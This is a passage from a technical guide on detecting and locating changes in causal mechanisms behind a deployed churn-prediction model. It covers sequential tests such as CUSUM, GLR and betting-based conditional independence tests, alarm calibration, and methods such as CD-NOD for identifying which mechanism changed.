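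### When the new mechanism is unknown

In practice, p₁ is unknown. Suppose CUSUM is tuned to the complete loss of the edge from churn risk to contacts, but the effect only halves. The average step is then exactly zero, so the sum reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation. If the effect doubles instead, the average step is −1.32 and the alarm will practically never go off. Tuning to the smallest decrease that matters is safer, although CUSUM would still miss an increase. A CUSUM tuned to a halved effect takes about 84 customers to detect a halving and 28 to detect a complete loss, compared with 21 for the CUSUM tuned to a complete loss.

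A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) removes the need to choose p₁. At each step it searches over all possible change points k and all values of the unknown parameters, and takes the combination that fits best. If only the effect of churn risk on contacts can change, the search over its size has a closed form. With r = C − 0.7Y as the residual under the reference mechanism,

Gₙ = max over k of (Σ Yᵢrᵢ)² / (2 Σ Yᵢ²),

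where both sums run from k to n. This statistic grows whether the effect weakens, strengthens or changes sign. To first order, its delay is still the threshold divided by the divergence of whatever change occurs.

The GLR needs a higher threshold than CUSUM for the same run length, because fitting one coefficient adds 0.5 on average to the log-likelihood ratio of any given stretch of data even when nothing has changed. The search over past change points also gets longer with every observation. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) identifies this as the GLR's main disadvantage and describes a compromise that estimates the new mechanism from a window of recent observations and uses the estimate as p₁ in the next CUSUM step. Since the estimate does not use the observation being scored, the bound eʰ still holds. A GLR also covers only the parameters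 it searches over, so the statistic above is not designed to detect a change in the variance of e₃.

### Betting against independence

Likelihood ratios require a model of the whole conditional distribution, but a conditional independence test can work with a less complete model. For example, if price and churn risk are independent given usage, a new edge from price to churn risk would break that independence. The service could watch for the edge by testing the independence, without specifying the form of the effect.

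For continual monitoring, the test has to be anytime-valid, meaning that its error guarantee holds no matter how often someone looks at the result. One way to achieve this is to bet against the hypothesis of independence. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation t, the bettor chooses a fraction λₜ of the wealth to risk and a payoff fₜ that is never below −1, and the wealth becomes

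Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(1 + λₜfₜ).

If the payoff averages zero or less under independence, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, and for α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. The factor by which the wealth changes is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis. Likelihood ratios are e-values too, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains, so CUSUM belongs to the same family.

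*Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) uses a predictive model to construct the bet. Applied to price and churn risk, the test has five steps.

1. Train a model on earlier customers to predict churn risk from usage and price.
2. For the next customer, draw a dummy price from the distribution of price given usage, without looking at the churn risk. In the example, this is a normal distribution with mean −0.4U and variance 0.8.
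3. Compute the model's prediction error twice, with the real price and with the dummy.
4. Increase the wealth if the real price gave the smaller error, and reduce it if the dummy did.
5. Update the model and repeat. Reject independence when the wealth reaches 1/α.

If price adds no information beyond usage, the real and dummy prices are interchangeable, so the bet is fair regardless of the model's quality. If price matters, bets based on a good model win more often than they lose. With 20% of the wealth staked on each bet and a win rate of 60%, wealth grows by about 2% per customer and typically reaches 20 after about 150 customers. Since the best fraction to stake is unknown in advance, Shaer and colleagues average the wealth over all fractions between 0 and 1.

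In simulations with 20 features, the test falsely rejected less than 5% of the time at every sample size. Beyond 1,000 observations, it was about as powerful as the fixed-sample test it was based on. The test was also applied to 1,555 HIV samples to find mutations associated with drug resistance. The wealth reached 20 after 240 samples for one mutation with a known major effect, but had reached only 6.5 by the end for another.

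In *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023) multiply the wealth by the ratio f(Y | P, U)/f(Y | U) instead of comparing prediction errors. They prove that if f is the true density, no other e-value makes the wealth grow faster on average. The expected log growth equals the conditional mutual information between price and churn risk given usage, a standard measure of dependence. Suppose price acquires a direct effect of 0.5 on churn risk. For a customer with average usage and a price one unit above average, a churn risk of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.47, and a churn risk of −1 multiplies it by 0.54. The average log growth is 0.091 per customer, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 33 customers and 10,000 after about 101. A CUSUM given both versions of the mechanism would reach 10,000 sooner, after 74 customers, because it also uses the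 known effect of usage.

In practice the density f must be estimated, and estimation errors slow the growth. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the bet on prediction errors more powerful, even though it is weaker in theory. Comparing two errors discards information but avoids modelling the full density.

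### Estimating the conditional law

Both tests make the "Model-X" assumption that the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variables is known exactly. In the example, this is the distribution of price given usage. If the service only has an estimate, the dummy prices differ slightly from real ones, and a long enough test will detect the difference and wrongly reject independence. Shaer and colleagues found such errors only when the estimate was far from the truth, but their simulations had finite length. Grünwald and colleagues bound the excess rate of false rejections after N observations by a distance between the true and estimated distributions. For normal data and an estimate from m separate records, this distance grows at most in proportion to √(N/m). If the service never enlarges its reference sample, the guarantee weakens as the monitor runs and eventually no longer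 limits the rate of false rejections.

The assumption holds by design if researchers assign the tested variable at random, as in a clinical trial. Randomising prices would not be enough in the churn example, because usage responds to price, and the distribution of price given usage also depends on that response. If the effect of price on usage doubled, the old dummy prices would have the wrong distribution, and the test could reject independence even though price still had no direct effect on churn risk.

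Conditional independence tests require some assumption about the data distribution. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, cite a proof that no such test can control false rejections for all continuous distributions and still have useful power. At any sample size, the dependence can involve details of the conditioning variable that are too fine for the test to detect. A later proof extends this result to sequential tests.

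He and Sutherland's test, SKCI (Sequential Kernel Conditional Independence), does not require the exact distribution. It uses earlier data to estimate how usage predicts price and churn risk, then subtracts each prediction from the observed value. If price and churn risk are independent given usage, the products of the two remainders average zero at every level of usage. SKCI uses kernels to check many nonlinear versions of these products at once. The payoff measures how closely the products in a new batch resemble those in earlier data, relative to how closely the earlier ones resemble each other. This scaling keeps the bets from becoming tiny when the dependence is weak. SKCI then shifts the payoff downwards and cuts it off at −1, so that the wealth cannot become negative and the bet stays approximately fair. It uses each batch first to test, then to calibrate the shift, and finally to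 train the two predictors.

He and Sutherland prove that the probability of a false rejection within T batches is at most α exp(Σ λₜuₜ), where uₜ bounds how far the bet in batch t is from being fair. One part of uₜ is proportional to the product of the two prediction errors. Two errors of 0.1 contribute in proportion to 0.01, so moderately good predictions can be enough. The other parts depend on the batch size and do not shrink over time. With bets of constant size, the bound grows with every batch and cannot limit false rejections for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

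The experiments compared SKCI with three earlier sequential tests, including Shaer and colleagues' test, with each test learning the conditional distributions as data arrived. One experiment used car-insurance records from four US states to test whether premiums depended on a neighbourhood's minority status, given the drivers' risk factors. To create data without such dependence, the researchers shuffled premiums among drivers with similar risk. On these data, two of the earlier tests wrongly rejected independence almost every time. Shaer and colleagues' test made fewer errors but had little power. SKCI rarely rejected wrongly and detected the dependence in the original data at least as often as the others. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues have since derived tighter error bounds for estimated distributions. Their bounds take account of the test statistic used, whereas the earlier bounds for Model-X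 tests cover the worst possible statistic.

### From dependence to change

Suppose the service starts betting at deployment on an edge from price to churn risk, and the edge appears 1,000 customers later. If the service always uses the ratio best for an effect of 0.5, the log of the wealth falls by 0.096 per customer before the edge appears, to about −96. The wealth would then need more than 1,100 further customers to reach 10,000, instead of the 101 needed if betting had started when the edge appeared. Smaller bets would reduce the loss but also slow the later growth.

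The solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test rejects. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) uses this construction, which goes back to Lorden, to detect changes in the mean of a stream. If each test has level α, the average run length is at least 1/α. To average at most one false alarm per 10,000 customers, the service lets a test reject only when its wealth reaches 10,000. The service detects changes faster this way, but it can no longer guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. It can save computation by starting a test with each batch instead of each customer.

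This construction turns a test for dependence into a detector for a new edge only if the two variables were independent before. In the earlier example with a rival's unrecorded offers, price and churn risk are weakly dependent given usage from the start. The best bet on this dependence grows by 0.0035 per customer, so it would reach 10,000 after about 2,700 customers. The alarm would be false because the dependence is real but not new, and it would recur after every restart.

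A test of independence is poorly suited to detecting when an existing edge weakens or disappears. Churn risk and contacts are dependent from the start, so the test rejects quickly and gives no further signal when the effect halves. When the edge disappears, independence becomes true, and a bet against it is no longer expected to make money.

The same method can test for change if the dummy values come from the reference mechanism. For each customer, the service would simulate a contact count from the reference mechanism, given the customer's churn risk, and bet that a model can distinguish it from the real count. The two counts are interchangeable until the edge weakens, strengthens or disappears. This test replaces the Model-X assumption with the assumption that the reference mechanism is known, so errors in the training-period estimate can again cause false alarms. The main experiments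 of Shaer and colleagues and of He and Sutherland do not cover this use, because the dependence in each stream is either present or absent throughout.

### Intervening to speed up detection

All the tests so far depend on informative customers arriving. Xu and Zhang instead intervene on the system so that each observation provides more evidence. They assume linear effects, normal noise, no hidden confounders and a known reference model. They also assume that only one edge weight, noise mean or noise variance changes, by an amount between known limits.

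Their method first whitens the data by subtracting from each variable the value that its parents predict, then dividing the remainder by the standard deviation of the noise. In the churn example, the whitened variables are P, U + 0.5P, Y + 0.8U and C − 0.7Y. Before a change, they are independent standard normal variables. If the effect of usage on churn risk halves, only the formula for Y + 0.8U changes, to 0.4U + e₂. This whitened variable then has a larger variance and is correlated with usage, but its mean is still zero.

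If the service could hold usage at 3 for every customer, the mean of Y + 0.8U would shift from 0 to 1.2, and the other whitened variables would stay independent and unchanged. The divergence would rise from 0.1 to 0.72, and the delay would fall from 92 customers to 13. In general, setting the variable at the start of the changed edge to c gives a divergence of Δ²c²/(2σ²), where Δ is the change in the edge weight and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the variable at the end of the edge.

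A badly chosen intervention can hide the change. Holding usage fixed cuts the edge from price to usage, so a change in that edge would not appear in the data. Intervening downstream of a change does not help either, and no intervention magnifies a change in the mean or variance of the noise. Because the edge that will change is unknown, Xu and Zhang estimate the effect of each intervention from a window of recent data. They usually choose the intervention with the largest estimated divergence, but sometimes intervene at random to keep the estimates for the other variables current.

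The method has two versions. Multi-AI combines all the whitened variables in one test and estimates their correlations, so its window must grow with the square of the number of variables, p. Max-AI runs a separate CUSUM for each variable and can use a shorter window, but it relies more heavily on the assumption of a single change. Its threshold rises from ln γ to ln γ + ln p to cover all p variables.

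Xu and Zhang prove that, as the required run length γ grows, the delay of both versions approaches ln γ divided by the divergence under the best available intervention. No detector with the same intervention values can do better to first order. But the proof requires the window to be much shorter than ln γ. For one false alarm per 10,000 observations, ln γ is 9.2, whereas the shortest window in the experiments was 20. The theorem therefore can't be used to judge how close to optimal the method is at such a run length.

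The simulations used graphs with 4 to 12 variables and 1,000 runs per setting. Both versions detected changed edges sooner than variants that never intervened or intervened at random. Max-AI was the fastest when one edge changed, and Multi-AI was slightly faster when three or four changed. The two case studies, on the chemistry of a marine ecosystem and on mindfulness questionnaires, also used simulated data, with parameters from published models. The paper does not compare either version with other kinds of detector.

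The interventions were also very large. Xu and Zhang choose the values so that the best intervention beats every alternative by a fixed margin. With their usual margin of 1, a smallest change of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the values must be at least √(2/0.01). That is about 14 standard deviations of the noise, further from the average than any firm could set its prices.

A deployer can use the idea on a smaller scale if it already controls a variable that comes before the edge being tested. The service cannot set usage, but it can set prices. If it charged every customer three units above average, the delay in detecting the halved effect of usage would fall from 92 customers to 35, but churn risk would rise by 1.2 before the change and by 0.6 after it. A discount of the same size gives the same divergence and lowers churn risk, but reduces revenue. Randomly setting each price two units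 above or below average would keep the average price unchanged and reduce the delay to 58. The service could also vary reminders or the order of recommendations, but it cannot vary a customer's age or the state of the economy. A hospital could not reasonably alter treatments just to test its monitor.

Some systems already intervene all the time for reasons other than detecting change. Peng, Zhang and Mitra (2024), in *Asymmetric Graph Error Control with Low Complexity in Causal Bandits*, study systems that choose an intervention in every round to maximise a reward, while the causal graph is unknown and may change. With N variables there are 2ᴺ combinations of interventions, so data on any one combination are scarce. But each variable's incoming edges have only two states, with and without an intervention on that variable, so if the system cycles through all the combinations, half of the data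 apply to each state. The method therefore checks each variable and its incoming edges separately for changes, and relearns only the parts that have changed. A recommendation system that already experiments in this way could obtain evidence about changes with little extra work.

### Dating a change in stored records

If the records are already complete, a method can use data from both sides of a possible change. *Causal Discovery-Driven Change Point Detection in Time Series* (Gao, Addanki and colleagues, 2024) introduces Causal-RuLSIF, which looks for when each variable's mechanism changed. The method assumes discrete values and at most one change per variable but makes no assumption about the form of the mechanisms.

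The method runs PCMCI on successive intervals and pools the parents it finds for each variable. It then groups each variable's observations by the values of these parents. As long as the mechanism is intact, observations in the same group follow the same distribution, so the method can treat them as independent draws even though the original series depends on its own past. Within each group, two adjacent windows slide through the data, and the method estimates the relative Pearson divergence between their distributions. This divergence compares one distribution with a mixture of both, so the density ratio cannot become infinite. The estimated change point is where the divergence is largest across all groups.

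Gao and colleagues tested Causal-RuLSIF on three binary series of 6,000 observations. When each variable depended only on its own previous value, some simpler methods were more accurate. Causal-RuLSIF did better once variables depended on more parents, because the other methods could not separate a change in a mechanism from the influence of the parents. But the accuracy of Causal-RuLSIF fell as the number of parents increased, because each additional binary parent doubles the number of groups.

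Causal-RuLSIF could help the service date a change after CUSUM or a betting test raises an alarm. It cannot replace the online alarm, because it needs data from after the change to fill its windows and has no threshold that fixes an average run length. On hourly readings of coarse dust from three California counties, it placed one change in each series, on 1 February, 4 April and 8 May 2023. The true dates are unknown, and the method would have returned a date for each county even if nothing had changed.

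## Calibrating the alarm

Even in a stable system, sampling error makes relearned causal graphs differ from one another, and the differences become more common as the number of variables grows.

### Why two windows rarely give the same graph

Suppose engineers run PC on two consecutive windows of data, each with 20 variables and therefore 190 pairs. If no pair had a true edge and PC tested each pair once at the 1% level, it would keep 1.9 false edges per window on average. The actual number is lower because PC tests many pairs several times and deletes an edge as soon as one test finds independence. But the false edges arise by chance and mostly differ between windows, so edges seem to appear and disappear.

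Weak true edges add to the problem. If PC finds an edge with probability π in any one window, two independent windows disagree about it with probability 2π(1 − π). They disagree half the time if π is 0.5 and 18% of the time if π is 0.9. With ten such edges, the two graphs agree on all ten about 0.1% of the time if π is 0.5 and 14% of the time if π is 0.9.

Edges this unstable occur in practice. *CoLaDAG* (2026), a study of gut bacteria in mice, uses the average of 2π(1 − π) to measure instability. When the researchers relearned their main graph on 20 resamples of the mice, the median edge appeared in only 45% of the resamples.

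The one-in-a-thousand figure assumes that the ten edges vary independently. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023) points out that errors in different edges may be correlated. If all ten edges always appeared and disappeared together, the graphs would agree half the time. A single unstable test can also make graphs disagree often. In the churn example, the missed correlation that reverses an arrow occurs in 14% of windows of 100 customers, which alone makes two windows disagree in about 24% of comparisons.

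Engineers can estimate π by bootstrap, but *Towards Automated Causal Discovery* (2024) warns that the estimate is not the probability that the edge is true. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) cites earlier work in which the estimate and the probability generally matched for one algorithm, but they can also differ widely. In *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (2026), two methods analysed the same brain scans. One inferred that the first of two brain components caused the second in 79% of resamples, and the other inferred the reverse in 86%, so at least one of these stable results must be wrong.

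### When to compare graphs and when to test mechanisms

If engineers do compare graphs, they need to know how much two learned graphs differ even when the system has not changed. They can simulate many pairs of windows from the reference model, learn a graph from each window and count the differences within each pair. An observed count deserves attention only if it exceeds, say, the 99th percentile of the simulated counts. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) similarly calibrated a related statistic that measures how much a graph changes with the conditioning depth. On biological recordings, the statistic ranged from 0.048 to 0.083, while the 95% critical values ranged from 0.117 to 0.175, so chance could explain all the apparent changes in the graph.

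Even a calibrated comparison of graphs discards evidence, because it records only whether each edge is present. If the effect of usage on churn risk halves, the edge remains and the comparison misses the change. If engineers trust the reference graph to identify each variable's parents, it is better to keep the graph fixed and test its mechanisms. They can look for a new edge by testing the independence that it would break. Relearning the whole graph makes more sense as a periodic review, or when so much has changed that the old parent sets are no longer useful.

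Changes of direction need separate treatment. A method that returns a single graph, such as NOTEARS, may return P → U one week and U → P the next, even though the two graphs fit the data equally well. Comparing equivalence classes instead of single graphs avoids this false alarm but can miss a real reversal within a class. Suppose the firm starts to set prices according to usage, with P = −0.4U plus noise of variance 0.8, and usage no longer responds to price but keeps its variance of 1.25. The joint distribution of all four variables is then the same as before, so no test on these data can detect the reversal, even though raising prices would no longer reduce usage. The service could detect it only by varying prices experimentally.

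### Testing many mechanisms together

A service that tests all four mechanisms has four chances to raise a false alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that K detectors together have an average run length of at least 1/β if each raises an alarm only when its evidence reaches K/β. The detectors may depend on one another, provided each stays valid for someone who sees all the data. For one false alarm per 10,000 customers, each of the four detectors needs a threshold of 40,000 instead of 10,000. On the log scale, h rises from 9.2 to 10.6, and the shortest delay, for the lost edge between churn risk and contacts, rises from 21 customers to 24. With 20 mechanisms, that delay would be 28 customers. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, there is little reason to leave out mechanisms that seem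 unlikely to change.

The service could also combine its four tests into one alarm. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic whose expected value grows by at most 1 per observation while nothing has changed. CUSUM is an example if the evidence is not put on the log scale. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the service can average its four statistics and raise an alarm when the average reaches 10,000. This alarm never comes later than the separate ones, because the average is at least 10,000 whenever one of the four reaches 40,000. But it does not indicate which mechanism changed.

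A long average run length does not make any particular alarm trustworthy. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that a monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even in a stable system, where every reported change is false. They can only bound the error relative to the time spent monitoring. With the thresholds above, the probability of a false alarm during 500 customers is at most 5%. Whether to believe an alarm also depends on how often real changes happen. If a real change occurs once in 50,000 customers and a false alarm once in 10,000, about five out of six alarms are false.

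### Serial correlation, seasons and hidden causes

The guarantee for CUSUM requires the reference mechanism to give the correct distribution of each observation conditional on all earlier ones. This can fail when consecutive customers are correlated, for instance because an outage affects everyone in the same week. Suppose a CUSUM watches for a rise of 0.5 in average usage at a given price, with h = 9.2, which is meant to guarantee an average run length of at least 10,000. If customers are independent, the random-walk approximation gives an average run length of about 80,000. If the noise in usage has a correlation of 0.3 from one customer to the next, the run length falls to about 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5 it falls to about 400.

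The service can fix this by including the past in the mechanism. It predicts each customer's usage from the price and the previous customer's deviation, then tests the residual. This restores the guarantee, but correlated customers provide less evidence than independent ones, so with a correlation of 0.3, the delay rises from 74 customers to 137.

Many standard test streams would not reveal this problem. *CaDrift* tested two real streams, electricity prices and weather, for serial correlation and found it in every feature and in the target. It found none in data from the widely used synthetic generators SEA and Sine.

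Seasonal variation can trigger an alarm every year. Suppose average usage swings 0.5 above and below its yearly mean and the service has 1,200 customers a year. For a third of the year, the average step of the same CUSUM is positive, and the sum climbs by about 33, more than three times the threshold. Adding the calendar month to the graph as a parent of usage solves this, but it requires several years of data, and a fault that recurs every January will then look normal. Software may also miss some seasonal variables. Barboza and colleagues searched the electricity data for cycles with a Fourier transform and found one only in the time-of-day feature, although other features were also seasonal.

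Hidden confounders are harder to handle because they cause alarms in the wrong place. In the earlier example, where the rival's offers became more variable, tests tuned to the resulting changes in the observed mechanisms of usage and churn risk would raise alarms after about 100 and 76 customers respectively, plus any label delay for churn risk. A higher threshold would only postpone these alarms, because the evidence keeps growing. Barboza and colleagues expect the same problem in detectors that track correlations between features. Two alarms close together at neighbouring variables are therefore a reason to look for an unrecorded common cause.

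### The window dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) raises the more fundamental objection that detecting drift by comparing windows is ill-posed, because the result depends on how the data is divided. To compare the distributions at the start and end of a stretch of data, a detector splits the stretch in two and treats each part as a sample from a single distribution. This works only if the split falls at the change, whose position is unknown.

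Their example is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises in small steps from 0 to 10. If the detector splits the data in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by 5, half the total rise. Moving the split brings one average closer to the mean at its end of the stream but takes the other farther from the mean at its end, so the averages still differ by about 5.

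In most real data streams, nobody knows when drift occurred, so researchers often judge a detector by whether it improves a model's accuracy. Gower-Winter and colleagues also object that accuracy can improve for reasons other than correct detection. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to improve accuracy more, up to a point, probably because each alarm retrains the model on newer data.

They tested this on 11 real or partly real streams. They paired four detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, with two simple classifiers, and ranked all methods by accuracy on each stream. The best combinations had a median rank of 9, where lower is better. They also retrained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) at fixed intervals on all past data, without a detector, and its median rank was 3. An adaptive forest with built-in detectors had a median rank of 2, but it could update after every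 observation. When they restricted the online forests to the same schedule as the retrained ones, a retrained forest was the most accurate on all 11 streams.

This is good evidence that a strong classifier with regular retraining can make a detector unnecessary for accuracy. It is weaker evidence against the detectors, because the experiment did not pair any of the four with random forests. The best detector helped when the classifier was held constant. Naive Bayes, one of the simple classifiers, had a median rank of 17 without adaptation, 12 with resets at fixed intervals and 9 with the best detector. The experiment also relied on a steady supply of labels, so a lender that waits months for its labels cannot retrain this way. Retraining on records from a faulty database join also would not repair the join.

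The claim that the problem is ill-posed also goes too far. The training period is a natural reference for a deployed model, because the model depends on the conditions in its training data. A sequential test such as CUSUM also doesn't require guessing the split, because it evaluates every possible starting time for the change and uses the one with the most evidence.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes even the need for a known reference. For every distribution that could have held throughout, its detector adds up the evidence against that distribution over all possible starting times. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these totals reaches a threshold A. The average run length is then at least A, whatever the stable distribution is. For a change of size Δ in the mean of data with normal-like tails and scale σ, the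 delay is at most about 2σ² ln A / Δ², the same as for a CUSUM given both means. This delay bound holds only if the change comes after a long enough stable period. A change at the very start would be undetectable because all the data would come from the new distribution.

Part of the objection still stands, because the main results of Saha and Ramdas assume independent observations and one abrupt change. Gradual drift has no single change point, and without further assumptions, serial correlation can be mistaken for drift. Rabel and Runge, for example, assume that a block of a given length has only a small probability of containing a switch between regimes. Such an assumption makes drift detection a well-defined problem, and engineers should choose it based on their knowledge of the system.

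Gower-Winter and colleagues still want detectors to show where and how a stream changed, which is also the aim of testing mechanisms. Their point about verification means that engineers cannot measure a monitor's accuracy from the alarms it raises in deployment, but they can measure it beforehand on stable records and on changes they plant.

### Trying the monitor before use

CaDrift generates data with such changes planted in it. It draws root variables from normal or uniform distributions and computes every other variable from its parents, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree. It makes consecutive records dependent by smoothing the root variables over time and carrying over part of the noise, N_t = ρN_{t−1} + ε_t. A later version by Barboza and colleagues adds seasonal cycles and a schedule that sets the time, length and type of each change, using the types in their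 causal classification. Each change can be abrupt, gradual or a return to an earlier state. The generator can also overwrite or delete single values, as a faulty sensor might, and users can hide some variables.

A trial should use the same label delay as the service. In one of the CaDrift experiments, labels arrived 100 records late and for only half the records. Average accuracy fell for each of the seven learners, by between 1 and 16 percentage points.

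Engineers can also fit the generator to their own system. Barboza and colleagues learned a graph from the first half of the electricity data and trained a neural network for each mechanism. The artificial data did not reproduce the seasonal pattern of many features, so such streams cannot replace real history. Engineers can also plant changes in real records, such as by replacing support contacts with draws from a new mechanism and leaving everything else unchanged. If all the artificial streams come from the monitor's own reference graph, the trial cannot reveal errors in that graph, so some streams should come from other plausible graphs and include hidden confounders.

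A full trial has five steps.

1. Divide the stable history in two. Learn the reference graph and its mechanisms from the earlier part, and keep the later part for testing.
2. Replay the later part and count the alarms. If there are none in 30,000 customers, the average run length is at least 10,000 with 95% confidence, assuming that false alarms occur at a constant rate. If the history is shorter, resample it in blocks of several weeks to preserve the serial correlation. Resampling single records makes a graph look too stable, as the mouse study found.
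3. Plant changes of known type and size. Include changes smaller and larger than the smallest one that matters, gradual changes, and changes that do not harm the model.
4. Run simple input and error monitors on the same streams, along with a model that retrains on a fixed schedule. Set every monitor's threshold to give the same measured run length, because otherwise the one with the most false alarms will seem the fastest.
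5. Report the run length, the delay, the share of changes that the monitor missed within a set period and the share of alarms that named the right mechanism. Count alarms before the planted change separately. With 100 alarms, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

For the churn example, the table shows roughly what detection delays theory predicts for such a trial, counted in customers, using CUSUM tests tuned to each change. The tests monitor four mechanisms, three features (price, usage and contacts) or a single stream of prediction errors. The threshold for each of these sets allows one false alarm per 10,000 customers across the whole set. An asterisk marks delays that don't include the wait for labels.

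| Planted change | Mechanism tests | Single-feature tests | Error test | Model's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of P rises by 1 | 21 | 21 | No change to detect | 0.671 |
| Effect of P on U doubles | 85 | 159 | No change to detect | 0.671 |
| Effect of U on Y halves | 106* | 1,500 | 2,200* | 0.761 |
| Edge from Y to C disappears | 24* | 126 | 66* | 1.307 |

The error test correctly raises no alarm for the two harmless changes, whereas the other tests raise alarms that someone has to investigate. But when the effect of usage halves, the model's error rises by only 13%, so the error test needs about 20 times as many customers as the mechanism tests to detect the change. The single-feature tests need no labels, so they detect the lost edge first if labels arrive more than about 100 customers late.

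A real monitor will be slower than the table suggests, because nobody can tune it to a change in advance. If its run length in the trial is far below 10,000, the likely causes are serial correlation, seasonality or a poorly estimated reference mechanism, and the service's operators should correct these before raising the threshold.

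## Finding which mechanism changed

Once the subscription service accepts an alarm as real, it can use slower, more general methods to look for the changed mechanism in stored records from before and after the change. It should confirm the result on customers who arrived after the alarm. The alarm goes off when the data look most unusual, so the data that triggered it tend to overstate the change.

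### Time as a variable in the graph

The earlier discussion of which predictions a change can affect assumed known arrows from a variable T to every variable whose mechanism changed. *Discovery and Visualization of Nonstationary Causal Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) proposed learning these arrows from data. T is either a time stamp or a label marking each record as before or after the change, and the algorithm treats it as one more variable. If a variable is independent of T given its parents, its mechanism has not changed.

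Suppose the effect of usage (U) on churn risk (Y) halves. The variance of churn risk falls from 1.8 to 1.2 and that of support contacts (C) from 1.88 to 1.59, so separate tests of the four variables could flag both. But customers with the same churn risk contact support as often as before, so contacts are independent of T given churn risk, and the only arrow from T goes to churn risk.

Huang and colleagues later developed the idea into a method called CD-NOD, which works as follows.

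1. Connect every pair of variables, including T.
2. Delete the edge between T and a variable if the two are independent, either outright or given some set of the other variables. The variables that keep their edge to T have changed mechanisms.
3. Delete the edge between any two other variables if they are independent given some set of the rest, which may include T.
4. Orient every remaining edge at T so that it points away from T.
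5. Where T → A – B and B has no edge to T, look at the set that separated B from T. If it contained A, orient the edge as A → B. If not, orient it as B → A.
6. Where A and B both have edges to T, choose the direction in which the two mechanisms change more independently of each other.
7. Orient further edges with the propagation rules of PC.

The independence test has to be general, because partial correlation, the usual choice for linear data, would miss the halved effect. If churn risk is still predicted from usage with the old slope, the errors average zero both before and after the change, so they are uncorrelated with T. Huang and colleagues use a kernel test that can detect other forms of dependence. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times as many customers take about a thousand times as long. It therefore suits a few thousand records around the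 alarm better than the whole stream.

CD-NOD allows hidden confounders only if their values depend on nothing but time, an assumption called pseudo causal sufficiency. A rival's offer that goes to everyone and changes gradually over the year satisfies this assumption. All customers on a given date face the same offer, so conditioning on T removes its influence. Offers that reach only some customers, as in the earlier examples, violate the assumption, and CD-NOD can then draw arrows from T to the wrong variables.

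The method also needs a form of faithfulness. Suppose the effect of usage halves while the variance of e₂ rises from 1 to 1.6. The variance of churn risk stays at 1.8, so churn risk is independent of T when nothing else is known. Step 2 then deletes the edge between them, although the mechanism has changed.

Huang and colleagues tested the detection of changed mechanisms on simulated systems with six variables and 600 to 1,500 observations. The F1 scores were between 0.93 and 0.97, but flagging all six variables every time would have scored about 0.90, because at least four of the six mechanisms changed in every system. The better evidence is that 97% to 100% of the flagged variables had changed, compared with about 83% for flagging everything. The simulations did not cover the case that matters most after an alarm, in which one mechanism out of many has changed.

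### How changes help to orient edges

The training data left all three edges of the churn chain undirected, and the halved effect orients two of them. Usage is independent of T without conditioning on churn risk, so step 5 gives U → Y. Contacts are independent of T only given churn risk, which gives Y → C. The edge between price (P) and usage stays undirected, although a change in the mechanism of price or usage would have oriented the whole chain. A change can therefore replace some of the background knowledge that PC needed.

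Step 6 covers pairs in which both mechanisms changed. Suppose the variance of prices is 1 in some months and 4 in others, while the effect of price on usage switches independently between −0.5 and −1. In the causal direction, knowing the variance of prices in a month does not help to predict the effect. In the reverse direction, p(U) and p(P | U) change together. When the variance of usage is 1.25, the best prediction of price from usage is −0.4U, and when the variance is 5, it is −0.8U. Huang and colleagues measure this dependence with kernels and choose the direction in which it is smaller.

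The comparison needs a history with many changes. With only one period before and one after, each factor changes once, and the normalised measure equals 1 in both directions regardless of the data. After a single alarm, only step 5 and the propagation rules can orient more edges.

### Which variables would undo the drift

Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, ask what someone would have to control to reverse a drift. They call a set of variables a drift-reversing intervention if giving those variables their earlier joint distribution restores the earlier distribution of all the variables.

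Their first theorem assumes that nothing in the system affects time. The data observed at time t then have the same distribution as if someone had set the time to t, so drift exists exactly when setting the time would affect the data. Nobody can set the time, but the theorem gives a precise meaning to an arrow from time to a variable.

The second theorem also assumes a faithful causal graph that includes time. It has four parts.

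1. Time has no parents.
2. Time has children exactly when there is drift.
3. Every drift-reversing set contains all the children of time.
4. The children of time, together with all their ancestors other than time, form a drift-reversing set.

The churn example shows why the ancestors matter. Suppose that, after the effect of usage has halved, the service could give each customer a churn risk drawn at random from the old distribution. Churn risk and contacts would each have the same distribution as before the change, but churn risk would no longer depend on usage, so the correlation between those two would be 0 instead of the original −0.67. To restore that correlation, the service would have to control usage too. Controlling usage would break its link to price, so the service would then have to control price as well.

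The third theorem covers interventions that may depend on the values of a variable's parents. Intervening on the children of time is then enough to undo the drift, and none of them can be left out. Restoring the old rule Y = −0.8U + e₂ would undo it without any control over usage or price. This result is more useful for monitoring because it identifies only the mechanisms that changed, although it may not be possible to restore them.

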